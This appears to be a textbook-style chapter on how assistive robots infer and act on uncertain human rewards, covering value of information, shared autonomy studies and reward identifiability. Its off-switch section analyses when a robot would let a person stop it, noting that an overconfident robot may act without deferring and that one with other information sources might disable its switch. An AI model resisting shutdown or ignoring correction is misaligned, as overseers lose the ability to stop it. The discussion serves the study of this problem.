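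For most of the reaching tasks, the robot in the joystick study interpreted people literally, using the ordinary noisily rational model, while encouraging them to become more pedagogic. Milli and Dragan also suggest this approach, and their ranking explains its appeal. With a literal robot, a person who switches from acting literally to teaching never lowers the payoff, as long as the teaching is any good. If people ignore the encouragement, the robot does no worse than before. This approach would not be enough in the block game when the starting belief is below 1/3, because a literal robot then has no useful code to reveal. The robot would have to interpret people pragmatically and also show them that a block at the side means the wide shape.

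## Acting while the reward is still uncertain

However a robot interprets people's actions, it ends up with a belief about what they want, and its designer must decide how it acts on that belief. The robot can act on the single most likely reward (a *point estimate*). It can average the candidate rewards, weighted by how likely it believes each one is, and do whatever is best under that average. Or it can plan with the whole belief, accounting for what it may still learn and how that could change its later actions.

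Suppose a robot helping with breakfast estimates a 0.6 probability that the person wants pancakes and a 0.4 probability that they want waffles. Cooking the right breakfast earns a reward of 10, and cooking the wrong one loses 10. The robot could instead mix a batter that works for both and leave the cooking to the person, which earns 4. It could also ask first, which reduces the reward by 1 because it interrupts the person, and then cook what they want.

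| How the robot uses its belief | What it does | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the most likely reward | Cooks pancakes | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Maximises the average reward | Mixes the batter | 4 |
| Plans with the whole belief | Asks, then cooks | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The robot with the point estimate expects a reward of 10, because it plans as if the person certainly wanted pancakes. It would plan the same way if that probability were only 0.51. The average-reward robot is more careful but never asks, because under any fixed reward, asking lowers the total reward by 1 without producing breakfast. Asking is useful only to a robot that can plan to cook different things depending on the answer.

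The *value of information* is how much more the robot can earn with an answer than without one, here 10 − 4 = 6. Asking is worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than 6, but it becomes less useful as the robot grows more confident. If the likelier breakfast has probability *p*, cooking it immediately earns 20*p* − 10 on average, while asking always earns 9. The two are equal at *p* = 0.95, so above that the robot should cook without asking. The average-reward robot starts cooking at *p* = 0.7, when cooking becomes better than mixing batter.

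The threshold depends on the stakes. If the wrong breakfast lost 100 instead of 10, the robot would do better to ask until it was about 99% sure. If instead each question reduced the reward by 3, it would do better to ask only until it was 85% sure.

### When the average reward is enough

In their 2016 paper on cooperative IRL, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues divide robot training into a learning phase, when the person and the robot both act, and a deployment phase, when the robot acts alone and receives no more information about the reward. They prove that the best policy in the deployment phase maximises reward for the mean of the robot's belief about the reward parameters θ.

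In the paperclips game, for example, a person might make two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. A robot that sees two staples then considers every value from 0 to 1/3 equally likely, so it should act as though θ were 1/6, the mean of that range. At that value, 90 staples are worth 75, a mixed batch is worth 50 and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes staples.

The proof extends Ramachandran and Amir's result about a learner that must settle on one policy now. Let $V^{\pi}(\theta)$ be the expected total reward of policy π if the true parameter is θ, and let $\bar\theta$ be the mean. When the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights θ,

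$$\sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\, V^{\pi}(\theta) = V^{\pi}(\bar\theta)$$

This holds because a robot that will learn nothing more behaves in the same way whatever θ turns out to be.

This no longer works if the robot can ask about breakfast. It will then cook whichever the person wants, pancakes or waffles, so what it does depends on θ. The average reward is 2 for pancakes and −2 for waffles, and no combination of those numbers gives the 9 that the robot earns by asking.

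The theorem therefore supports fitting a reward and then optimising it if the robot will work unsupervised after training, though the reward to optimise is the mean, not the most likely one. With nobody to ask, a robot that optimises the mean earns 4 by mixing batter, while one that optimises the most likely reward earns 2. The theorem doesn't support this approach for a robot that works beside someone, because the robot could learn more about what the person wants from whatever they do next.

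Many robots without a partner will also get more information about the reward. Designers usually write a reward, find a situation where the robot behaves badly, and revise it. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) proposes that the robot treat these future revisions as evidence still to come. The method looks for unusual environments where the current reward might fail and shows them to the designer during development. In an autonomous driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in new environments more quickly. A household robot that receives regular software updates is in a similar position, so its designer should hesitate to treat the day of sale as the end of learning.

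### Why an uncertain robot might accept an off switch

The value of information also gives a robot a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or tell a person its plan and wait for them to let it continue or switch it off.

Suppose the breakfast robot plans to make pancakes. Acting immediately earns 2 on average, as before, and switching itself off earns 0. If the robot waits, a person who always judges correctly will let it cook when they want pancakes and switch it off when they want waffles. Waiting therefore earns 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the robot does better by leaving the off switch alone. Waiting earns less than the 9 from asking because the person can use the switch to prevent pancakes but not to request waffles.

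Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person judges correctly, waiting for their decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot believes its plan could be either good or bad. The robot needs no separate instruction to value its off switch, because it learns from the person's decision whether the plan is worth carrying out.

This argument depends on the person's judgement. If they pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would earn only 1, and the robot would do better to act. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

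Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whichever breakfast they want. Waiting then earns 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting only if *e* is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot is more than 50% sure its plan is good, waiting is better only when its confidence is lower than the person's accuracy.

An overconfident robot may therefore ignore someone who could have helped it. Suppose it is 95% sure about the pancakes and the person judges correctly 90% of the time. By the robot's own estimate, acting earns 9 and waiting earns 8.5, so it acts. If the evidence justified only 60% confidence, acting would earn 2 and waiting would earn 5. A completely confident robot expects to gain nothing by waiting, and expects to lose by it if the person ever makes mistakes.

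Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about the value of its plan follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\dot\pi^H] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Δ is how much more the robot expects to earn by waiting than from its best alternative. The term $\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi^H]$ measures how much more likely the person is to allow the plan as its value rises. $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it just as often but at random. The robot gains from waiting if it is uncertain and the person responds strongly to the plan's value.

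In the researchers' calculations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and less when it was more uncertain than that. Excess uncertainty did more harm when there were more actions to choose from, because the robot became worse at picking a sensible plan to propose. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between a robot that is too sure to defer and one that defers too often to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reformulates the game to include people with limited rationality.

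The original game also leaves out other sources of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another way to learn might disable its switch, gather the information itself and then decide. A breakfast robot that could read the shopping list, for example, might have less reason to wait for the person. The off-switch result is therefore a good argument for keeping a robot uncertain, but it does not guarantee that an uncertain robot will accept correction.

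### Helping before the goal is clear

A robot can often help with several possible goals at once, as the breakfast robot does when it mixes the batter. Researchers have tested this in *shared autonomy*, where a person steers a robot and the robot adds its own movements. Most earlier systems used a *predict-then-act* approach, in which the robot waits until it is confident about one goal and then helps only with that goal.

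Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, treat the problem as a POMDP, with the person's goal as the hidden part of the state. Finding the best policy exactly is generally infeasible when movements are continuous, so they use an approximation:

$$Q^{HS}(b,u,a) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim b}\left[Q_g(x,u,a)\right]$$

Here *x* is the current state, *u* is the person's joystick input and *a* is the robot's movement. $Q_g$ is the cost still to come if the goal is *g* and the robot acts as well as possible for that goal from then on. The robot averages this cost over its belief *b* about the goal and picks the movement with the lowest average. This method, called hindsight optimisation, differs from maximising one average reward because it uses the best continuation for each goal separately. Moving forward can therefore have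 a low average cost when two objects are both ahead of the robot, even though it will later have to choose between them.

The approximation assumes that the robot will know the goal by the next step, so it never gathers information on purpose. If waiting had no penalty, the breakfast robot would wait instead of taking the penalty of 1 for asking, and it would keep waiting if the person gave no sign of what they wanted. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable for shared autonomy, because someone steering a robot constantly provides information about their goal.

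The robot infers the goal with maximum-entropy IRL, assuming that the person steers without considering the robot's help. It uses only the joystick inputs as evidence, because if it also used its own movements, it might drift towards a likely object and then count that drift as evidence that the person wanted that object.

In their first experiment, ten people with robotics experience used joysticks to make a robot arm pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They finished faster and with less joystick movement when the robot planned over all three objects than when it used predict-then-act. But they felt less in control, and one wrote, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". They tended to prefer predict-then-act, though the difference was not statistically significant.

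The second experiment used a commercial assistive arm and a harder task, in which people lined up a fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two directions at a time, so people had to switch modes to move and turn the fork. The researchers recruited 23 people and compared four methods: unassisted steering, predict-then-act, planning over several goals, and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite itself.

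For 69% of the time, the predict-then-act robot was not confident enough to help. On average, it took 29.4 seconds to start helping, while people using the robot that planned over all the bites had finished after 18.5 seconds. The slowest part of the task was turning the fork to point down, which came first and was necessary for every bite. People succeeded more often with the planning robot than with the predict-then-act robot, and ranked it higher. The autonomous robot was faster still, but one participant complained that it had ignored the marshmallow they wanted.

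These results probably exaggerate how much planning over several goals helps in general. The predict-then-act robot measured its confidence by the distance to the nearest target, so it could hardly be confident until the fork was close. Another measure might have let it help sooner, though probably with more wrong guesses. The feeding task also especially suited the planning robot, because the same slow first step was useful for every goal.

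In the third experiment, a person tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them. The robot had to work on a different box from the person. Javdani and colleagues recruited 28 people and included 26 in most of the analysis.

| | Fixed order | Predict-then-act | Planning over several goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's working time | 46.4 s | 56.7 s | 64.6 s |
| Total time | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |
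| People who had a collision | 12 | 8 | 0 |

The predict-then-act robot picked a box once it was at least 50% confident about where the person was going, and then stopped tracking the person. The planning robot kept adjusting to the person, which prevented collisions but slowed it down. Its motion planner was also less efficient, so planning over several goals does not explain all of the extra time. People gave lower ratings after a collision, but otherwise the method made no significant difference.

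The experiments support designing robots to help early when the same work is useful for several possible goals and the robot can easily change course. They are weaker evidence that people will like this help, since many users value control even when it means finishing later.

### Showing the belief instead of asking

Some people in the grasping experiment let the planning robot do most of the work and used the joystick only to correct it. The robot's model assumed that people ignored its help, so it did not account for this behaviour. A robot that displays its belief can make better use of it.

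Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, tested a display that showed the robot's belief in each goal as a percentage. In an online study with 25 people and an in-person study with 10, people were more willing to let the robot continue, or gave it less input, when they could see the percentages. The in-person participants also strongly preferred the display.

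The researchers then changed how the robot interprets people's inputs. In their model, the person prefers actions with a low cost

$$Q(s,a,\theta) = \text{dist}(s+a,\theta) - \text{dist}(s,\theta) + b(\theta)\,\lVert a \rVert$$

where *s* is the robot's position, *a* is the person's joystick movement and *b*(θ) is the robot's displayed belief in the person's goal. The first two terms measure how much closer the movement brings the robot to the goal, and the last is the effort. Effort counts for less when the robot has the wrong idea, because the person has a better reason to intervene.

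Suppose the display shows 80% for a fork and 20% for a spoon, and the person can either let go of the joystick or push it one unit towards the object they want. Letting go has a cost of 0. Pushing has a cost of −1 + 0.8 = −0.2 for someone who wants the fork and −1 + 0.2 = −0.8 for someone who wants the spoon. If people are noisily rational with α = 5, someone who wants the fork lets go 27% of the time, and someone who wants the spoon lets go 2% of the time. When the person lets go, the probability the robot assigns to the fork rises from 0.80 to 0.98.

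In the model without a display, effort always counts in full, so pushing has a cost of 0 for both people and the robot learns nothing when they let go. With the display, the robot can treat letting go as something like an answer, without interrupting the person. That inference would be wrong if the person had let go to answer the phone.

In a further in-person study, Hoegerman and colleagues found that combining the display with the new learning rule worked better than either alone. The early studies were small and used a few visible objects as goals. A list of percentages would be much harder to use if the robot were choosing among thousands of goals.

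### Keeping uncertainty when people correct the robot

People can also teach a robot by correcting what it does. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) gives the example of a robot carrying coffee past a laptop and a table. The user pushes the arm away from the laptop, and because the table is nearby, this also moves it away from the table. A robot that keeps only its best guess of what the user wants learns to avoid both. It has good evidence about the laptop, but the user may be happy for it to cross the table.

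A standard method compares the features of the robot's path with those of the corrected path and adjusts the reward weights by a fixed fraction of the difference. Losey and O'Malley replace the fixed fraction with a Kalman filter, an established way of updating an estimate while keeping track of its uncertainty:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + K\,(\phi_{\text{corrected}} - \phi_{\text{planned}})$$

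Here θ is the robot's estimate of the weights, $\phi_{\text{planned}}$ lists the features of the path it planned, and $\phi_{\text{corrected}}$ lists those of the path after the correction. The matrix *K* makes the robot learn more from a correction when it is less sure of a feature's weight. In a simplified case with one feature and a noise variance of 1, a weight with a variance of 1 moves by half the observed difference, and a weight with a variance of 0.01 moves by about 1% of it.

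The robot can also use its uncertainty to choose what to practise. Before each correction, it calculates which starting position or arrangement of objects would reduce its uncertainty most. If it knows about the laptop but not the table, it starts nearer the table, because it learns nothing from a small correction about an object too far from its path.

A simulation compared three robots across 48 environments, with a simulated user who corrected one point on the path each time. The two robots that tracked uncertainty learned faster than the one that kept only a best guess. Choosing the environment helped especially when the robot already knew one preference well but not the other. The test was fairly demanding because the simulated corrections were biased in ways the filter did not account for, but it involved no real people.

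Once the corrections end, Losey and O'Malley have the robot consider rewards one standard deviation above and below its estimate and plan for the worst of them. If the robot estimates a weight of 0.2 for crossing the table, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the plausible weights range from −0.3 to 0.7. A robot that used the mean would cross the table, but this one plans for −0.3 and goes around it.

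The theorem about deployment implies that the cautious robot earns less on average if its belief is accurate. A designer should use the mean if they trust both the belief and the reward's measure of how bad a spill would be. Caution makes more sense if the designer suspects that either is wrong, or cares more about avoiding the occasional disaster than about the average.

### Learning and acting in one policy

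*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) argues for combining learning and acting in one policy. Reward learning, which includes the observe-then-optimise pipeline, keeps the two separate. An assistance policy does both as needed, so the robot can consider how its actions will affect what it learns and which information it will need.

An assistance policy lets the robot skip questions whose answers would not change what it does. Suppose the robot does not know whether the person wants pancakes or waffles, or which of 20 teas they like best, and the cupboard contains only one kind of tea. A learning phase that tries to reduce all uncertainty might include many questions about tea. Under an assistance policy, the robot has no reason to ask them, since the answers would not change breakfast. Losey and O'Malley's robot could waste effort in this way because it chooses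 environments that reduce its overall uncertainty, even about objects it may never encounter again.

The robot can also ask at a better time. If the person is in the shower, a robot following an assistance policy can mix the batter and save its question for when they come out. A robot with a separate learning phase has to finish its questions before it starts work, and may ask about problems that never arise, such as what to do if the eggs run out.

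In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) build on this argument with an assistant that offers suggestions and lets the person decide. The assistant starts without knowing the person's reward or the biases that might lead them to reject good advice, and updates its belief about both as it observes their responses. To plan, it simulates many possible futures, drawing a new combination of reward and biases from its belief each time, and considers how much it would learn from each suggestion.

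In simulations of planning a day trip and managing a shop's stock, this assistant achieved significantly more reward than methods that first learned the reward and then took over the task. A version that could both advise and act did even better, but lost some of the safety of having a person approve each step.

The simulations do not isolate the benefit of learning and acting together, because the advising assistant also keeps the person in charge, which can be valuable on its own. In the off-switch game, letting the person reject a plan raised the average from 2 to 6 without changing the robot's belief. De Peuter and Kaski note that a robot acting alone has to be more cautious, since nobody will stop it from making a bad decision. A fairer test would also let a person reject the plans of the robot with the separate reward model.

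### The case for a separate reward model

Learning a reward first makes planning easier, because a robot with a single reward can treat planning as an ordinary Markov decision process, for which good algorithms already exist. Planning with the whole belief about the reward is much harder. Laidlaw and colleagues note that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings before their Minecraft experiments. Javdani and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is PSPACE-complete even for an assistant that only suggests actions for a person to accept or reject, so no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

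Despite this difficulty, robots can act under uncertainty in practice. Hindsight optimisation was fast enough to update the robot's movements 50 times a second, though only with a simple cost based on distance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have since given the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. An approximation in which the robot never asks questions may be enough if useful evidence arrives without the robot seeking it, but it removes much of the benefit of keeping a belief if the robot has to ask or experiment to find out what someone wants.

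A separate reward model can also be easier to inspect. An engineer can read the weights, try them on new situations and correct an obvious mistake before the robot moves. This is harder with a single neural network that has learned to ask questions, interpret the answers and act. But a designer can keep the robot's belief about the reward as a separate component that people can inspect, and still plan with the whole belief. The need for inspection is therefore a weak reason to replace the belief with a point estimate. The percentages in the study by Hoegerman and colleagues are an example of a belief that even users could inspect.

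### When the right goal is missing

A more serious objection is that a belief helps only if the true reward is among the candidates. Suppose the breakfast robot considers only pancakes and waffles, but the person wants an omelette. They take out eggs, then a bowl, a whisk and a pan. Imagine that each action is unlikely under either candidate but twice as likely for pancakes as for waffles. The robot's odds on pancakes start at 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1, and double with each action. After four actions they reach 24 to 1, a probability of 0.96. The robot is now so sure that it stops asking and cooks pancakes.

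Bayes' rule compares the candidate rewards only with one another, so the robot can become confident in one even if they all fit the behaviour badly. If several rewards explained the behaviour equally well, the robot would at least remain unsure. Confidence in the wrong reward also weakens the off-switch argument, because the robot then places little value on letting someone overrule it.

*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a robot that receives orders and sometimes departs from them to serve the person better. If the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, there is always some chance that it will take a worse action than it could have, however long it learns.

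A robot with a single fitted reward has the same problem if its model cannot represent what the person wants, so returning to the pipeline would not solve it. A robot comparing several candidates should check how well the best one explains the person's behaviour, as well as how far it is ahead of the others. In the omelette example, the robot should have treated four unlikely actions in a row as a sign that its model was missing something.

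Another option is to avoid listing goals. *AvE* (2020) proposes an assistant that tries to increase the person's ability to control their surroundings, whatever they want to do. Such a robot might clear the worktop and put the pans within reach. It could do this without knowing whether the person wants an omelette, but it would have no particular reason to cook one.

A designer who does keep a list could reserve a fixed 10% of the breakfast robot's belief for "something else". The robot would then never be more than 90% sure of pancakes. Since asking is worthwhile until it is 95% sure, it would ask every morning. Some owners would probably prefer an occasional wrong breakfast to being asked every day.

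## What demonstrations in one setting cannot show

A robot that stays uncertain about the reward still needs evidence, and watching a person work alone may provide very little. Suppose someone wheels a breakfast trolley from the kitchen to the sitting room every morning. They can take a 3-step route over bare floor or a 5-step route over carpet, and they choose the bare floor. The robot considers two explanations. In the first, each step reduces the reward by 1 and nothing else matters. In the second, crossing the carpet reduces the reward by a further 4 because the wheels drag.

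Both explanations predict the same choice until the robot opens a door that shortens the carpeted route to 2 steps. The last column assumes a noisily rational person with α = 1.

| Situation and explanation | Cost of bare route | Cost of carpeted route | Probability of bare route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door shut, steps only | 3 | 5 | 0.881 |
| Door shut, steps and carpet | 3 | 9 | 0.998 |
| Door open, steps only | 3 | 2 | 0.269 |
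| Door open, steps and carpet | 3 | 6 | 0.953 |

While the door stays shut, each trip over the bare floor multiplies the odds on the carpet explanation by 0.998/0.881, or about 1.13. A robot that starts with even odds would need to see 24 such trips in a row to be 95% sure of that explanation. With the door open, one trip over the bare floor multiplies the same odds by 3.5, and one trip over the carpet multiplies the odds on the steps-only explanation by 15.

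While the door is shut, the robot learns even less from watching a more careful person. With α = 3, it would need about 1,200 trips to tell the two explanations apart, because someone who almost never makes mistakes takes the bare route under either one. With the door open, a single trip by the same person would be enough.

The robot's ignorance does no harm until something changes. Suppose it settles on the steps-only explanation, opens the door and parks on the bare route, expecting the person to prefer the shortcut. Someone who minds the carpet now loses 6 in reward every morning instead of 3, even though the robot's reward explained everything it had seen. The person could have taught the robot about the carpet, or the robot could have asked, but a record of ordinary mornings includes no such teaching or questions.

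### Which ambiguities are harmless

If people always act perfectly, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. The noisily rational model rules this reward out unless people act completely at random, but many other rewards still fit. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows exactly which ones fit in a closely related model, where people also gain a little from varying their actions.

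They assume that the observer knows precisely how often the person takes each action in each state. The observer can then pick any value $v(s)$ for every state, and there will be one reward that explains the behaviour:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the observed probability of the action, λ is the amount of noise and *T* is the dynamics. In a home with 20 states and 4 actions, the reward has 80 entries. The behaviour supplies three independent probabilities per state, or 60 in total, which leaves 20 numbers free, one for each state.

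Changing these free numbers moves reward between the present and the future, which researchers call *potential shaping*. Suppose a home has a hall and a kitchen, and γ = 0.9. The robot adds 9 to the reward for entering the kitchen, subtracts 1 for each step spent there and subtracts 10 for leaving. Someone who goes in and comes straight out gains 9 and then loses 0.9 × 10 = 9. Someone who stays in the kitchen forever also gains 9 and loses a discounted total of 9. Every plan that starts in the hall has the same total as before, so no one can tell from the person's behaviour whether the robot has made this change.

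Now suppose the door jams. If the robot attaches the 9 points to the action of pushing the door, it earns them with every push and never reaches the kitchen, where it would lose them, so its best plan is to keep pushing forever.

A designer could attach the reward to the outcome instead, so that the robot earns the 9 points only when it gets through. But nobody in the demonstrations pushed the door and stayed in the hall, so the reward for that outcome could be anything. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved this more generally in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If the reward can depend on the next state, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have any average value wherever the dynamics change.

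The robot learns even less about the reward from an efficient expert, who visits few states. Someone who walks straight to the coffee never opens the biscuit tin. If the detour to the tin lowers the reward by 3, the robot can conclude that a biscuit is worth less than 3 to them, but it could be worth 2 or −100. This difference matters once the robot can bring the tin to the table.

When tasks go on indefinitely, a constant added to the reward in every state is the only ambiguity that never matters. Amin, Jiang and Singh proved in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any other difference between two rewards changes the best behaviour in at least one possible task. If a task can end early, a constant can matter too, because a bonus for every step would encourage the robot to prolong the task.

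| Change to the reward | In the original setting | After the dynamics change |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant everywhere | Harmless | Harmless, if the task cannot end early |
| Move reward between present and future | Harmless | Can matter if the reward belongs to the action |
| Change the reward for unreachable states | Harmless | Matters if they become reachable |
| Change the reward for states the expert avoids | Harmless within limits | Matters if they become easier to reach |

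### Watching in a second setting

Cao and colleagues also proved that demonstrations in two settings can be enough to determine the reward, up to a constant, if the people have the same reward but act under sufficiently different dynamics or with different discount factors.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "sufficiently different" into a test that a designer can run before collecting any demonstrations. It requires only the dynamics of the two settings:

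$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1$$

Each row of blocks covers one action, and $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ are the tables of transition probabilities for that action in the two settings. Each setting leaves one free number per state, 2|*S*| in total, and the condition means that the two settings together determine all but one of these numbers. In a simulated grid of 100 squares, the settings met this condition when moves went astray at random 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other.

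Some rewards remain hidden however many settings the observer uses. Rolland and colleagues proved this for any problem with a variable that changes independently of what the person does, such as the weather. Someone may love sunny mornings, but because they can't bring them about, their actions may not reveal it. Often this does not matter, because the part of the reward that can be inferred is enough. In a simulated grid with wind, the researchers never recovered the full reward, but after observing four experts in different winds, they had inferred enough of it to train an optimal policy for other wind patterns.

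This limitation may matter more for a robot partner, because the robot may be able to control variables that the person cannot. If only the robot can adjust the heating, it may never learn what temperature the person likes by watching them move around the house.

These results assume perfect knowledge of how people act. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that with a limited number of demonstrations, passing the rank test is not enough. Its example has two states, and the expert wants to be in the second. In one setting, the expert's actions have no effect on which state comes next, and in the other they have a tiny effect. The settings pass the test, but the expert behaves almost randomly in both, so a reward for being in the first state fits nearly as well. A robot that learned this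 reversed reward would do badly in a new setting where its actions had a substantial effect.

The same thing can happen with the trolley. If the robot's door shortened the carpeted route only from 5 steps to 4, each trip over the bare floor would multiply the odds of the carpet explanation by 1.36, and the robot would need ten trips to be 95% sure. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the pass-or-fail test with a measure of how different two settings are. They show that two sufficiently different settings give a reward that transfers to any dynamics, while their guarantee for a single setting covers only small changes in the dynamics.

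### What solo demonstrations leave out

In shared work, the next state depends on what both partners do. If the person and the robot have five actions each, there are 25 combinations in every state. A record of the person working alone covers at most five of them, those in which the robot does nothing. IRL usually assumes the dynamics are known, and Cao and colleagues point out that a long enough record of someone's behaviour also shows how their actions affect the world. But the robot has to learn the effects of the other 20 combinations from another source, such as a simulator or practice with the person.

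Solo demonstrations also leave out goals that the person cannot reach alone. Someone who would like the sofa by the window but cannot lift it will leave it where it is. An observer cannot learn from this where the person wants the sofa, and one who does not know that the person cannot lift it may conclude that they like it where it is.

The robot also has to predict how the person will respond to it. When it opens the door on the trolley route, the person may not notice and may carry on as usual. If the robot allows for a 50% chance of this, one trip over the bare floor multiplies the odds of the carpet explanation by 1.7 instead of 3.5. If it ignores this chance, it will mistake habit for a dislike of carpet. Recordings from before the robot arrived cannot show how often people notice what it does.

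### Letting the robot choose what it sees

A robot that can change the person's surroundings can use this to learn. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, studied a maze in which a person walks to a target that only they know while a robot unlocks doors. At the start of each round, the robot commits to a policy and the person sees it. From the person's point of view, the robot is then part of the environment, with dynamics

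$$T_{\pi^R}(s' \mid s, a^H) = \mathbb{E}_{a^R \sim \pi^R}\left[\,T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\,\right]$$

If the robot unlocks a door 80% of the time, a person who walks up to it gets through with probability 0.8. When the robot changes its policy, the person faces a different maze, and their path through it is a new demonstration. The robot can therefore test the possible targets by changing which routes are open.

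Kleine Büning and colleagues proved that a robot can learn the reward efficiently this way if its policy has a large enough effect on the dynamics. In simulated mazes and randomly generated problems, their robot estimated the reward much better than standard IRL did. The method would help less with a robot that can only hand over tools, and it depends on the person knowing what the robot will do.

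Amin and colleagues let the robot set the person's tasks. They divide the reward into a lasting part, such as how much the person dislikes carpet, and a known part that belongs to the task. The robot can then find the lasting part by varying the known part, as one might learn how much someone dislikes a chore by raising the payment until they accept. In each state, the person either stays or leaves for a place worth 0. If they stay, the sum of the two parts must be at least 0, and if they leave, the sum must be at most 0.

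A robot that is free to design any task can halve the range of possible rewards for all the states at once with each demonstration, but only if the person always acts perfectly and shows what they would do in every state. Under these conditions, if each reward lies between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find them all to within 0.01.

When the robot cannot choose the tasks, Amin and colleagues instead limit how often it gets them wrong. The person steps in with a demonstration only if the robot's plan falls short by more than a tolerance ε. For a reward with *d* unknown weights, the robot makes at most

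$$2d(d+1)\,\log\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}$$

mistakes, whatever tasks it meets and in whatever order. With three weights and a tolerance of 0.1, this is about 100. The figure is a worst case, and a robot that keeps meeting similar tasks should make far fewer mistakes, but an owner might give up on it well before the hundredth. The researchers also proved that any method must sometimes make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to *d*.

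More recently, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study which setting a robot should watch next when demonstrations are hard to collect. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they give the robot a fixed list of settings. The robot watches each in turn to estimate the reward roughly, then picks the setting that should teach it the most about what it still does not know. They prove that the reward lost by acting on the resulting estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, however long the list is. In a setting that is not on the list, the robot may lose more because of parts of the reward that none of the listed settings reveal, and more demonstrations in the listed settings do not reduce this further loss.

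In simulations, each method learned from 100 demonstrations and was then tested in 1,000 new settings. The table gives the worst loss of reward, multiplied by 100. The first column covers settings that differed from one another by similar amounts, and the second covers a mix of similar and very different settings.

| How the robot learned | Evenly varied settings | Unevenly varied settings |
|---|---|---|
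| IRL, choosing the most informative setting from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| IRL, taking the settings in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one setting | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning in one setting | 15.1 | 20.0 |

The last two rows go against the classic argument for IRL, that a reward transfers to new circumstances better than copied actions do. With demonstrations from only one setting, the inferred reward transferred worse than the copied actions. Most of the improvement came from using varied settings. Choosing the settings carefully helped a lot only when some were much more informative than others.

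The simulated experts make the method look more practical than it would be in a home. In a test with 100 mazes, the robot often chose mazes that had no solution. A simulated expert who cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that they do not prefer any of the squares they can reach. A real person would probably stop walking and complain, so the robot would not get this evidence.

### Acting on a reward that may not transfer

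A designer who cannot collect demonstrations in more settings can at least find out how much worse a robot might perform because of the ambiguity. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, criticise the most popular IRL methods for picking an arbitrary reward from all those that fit the demonstrations and treating it as the true one. They propose choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit.

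Suppose the robot takes over the trolley after the door opens, and both explanations still fit what it has seen. If only steps matter, the carpeted route is best and the bare route is worse by 1. If the carpet matters, the bare route is best and the carpeted route is worse by 3. A robot that happened to pick the steps-only reward could lose 3, while the cautious robot takes the bare route and loses at most 1. If it may choose at random, taking the carpeted route a quarter of the time limits its average loss to 0.75 under either explanation.

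Lazzati and Metelli use this smallest worst loss to measure how uninformative the data are for the job. The framework that Skalse and colleagues developed can show whether all the rewards that fit the data are equivalent for the job, but not how much any differences matter. With Lazzati and Metelli's measure, a designer can decide to accept a loss of 0.75 but collect more demonstrations if the loss is 75. The measure can be hard to compute, though. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm covers the simpler problem of judging how much better one policy is than another, and they tested it only in a small illustrative experiment.

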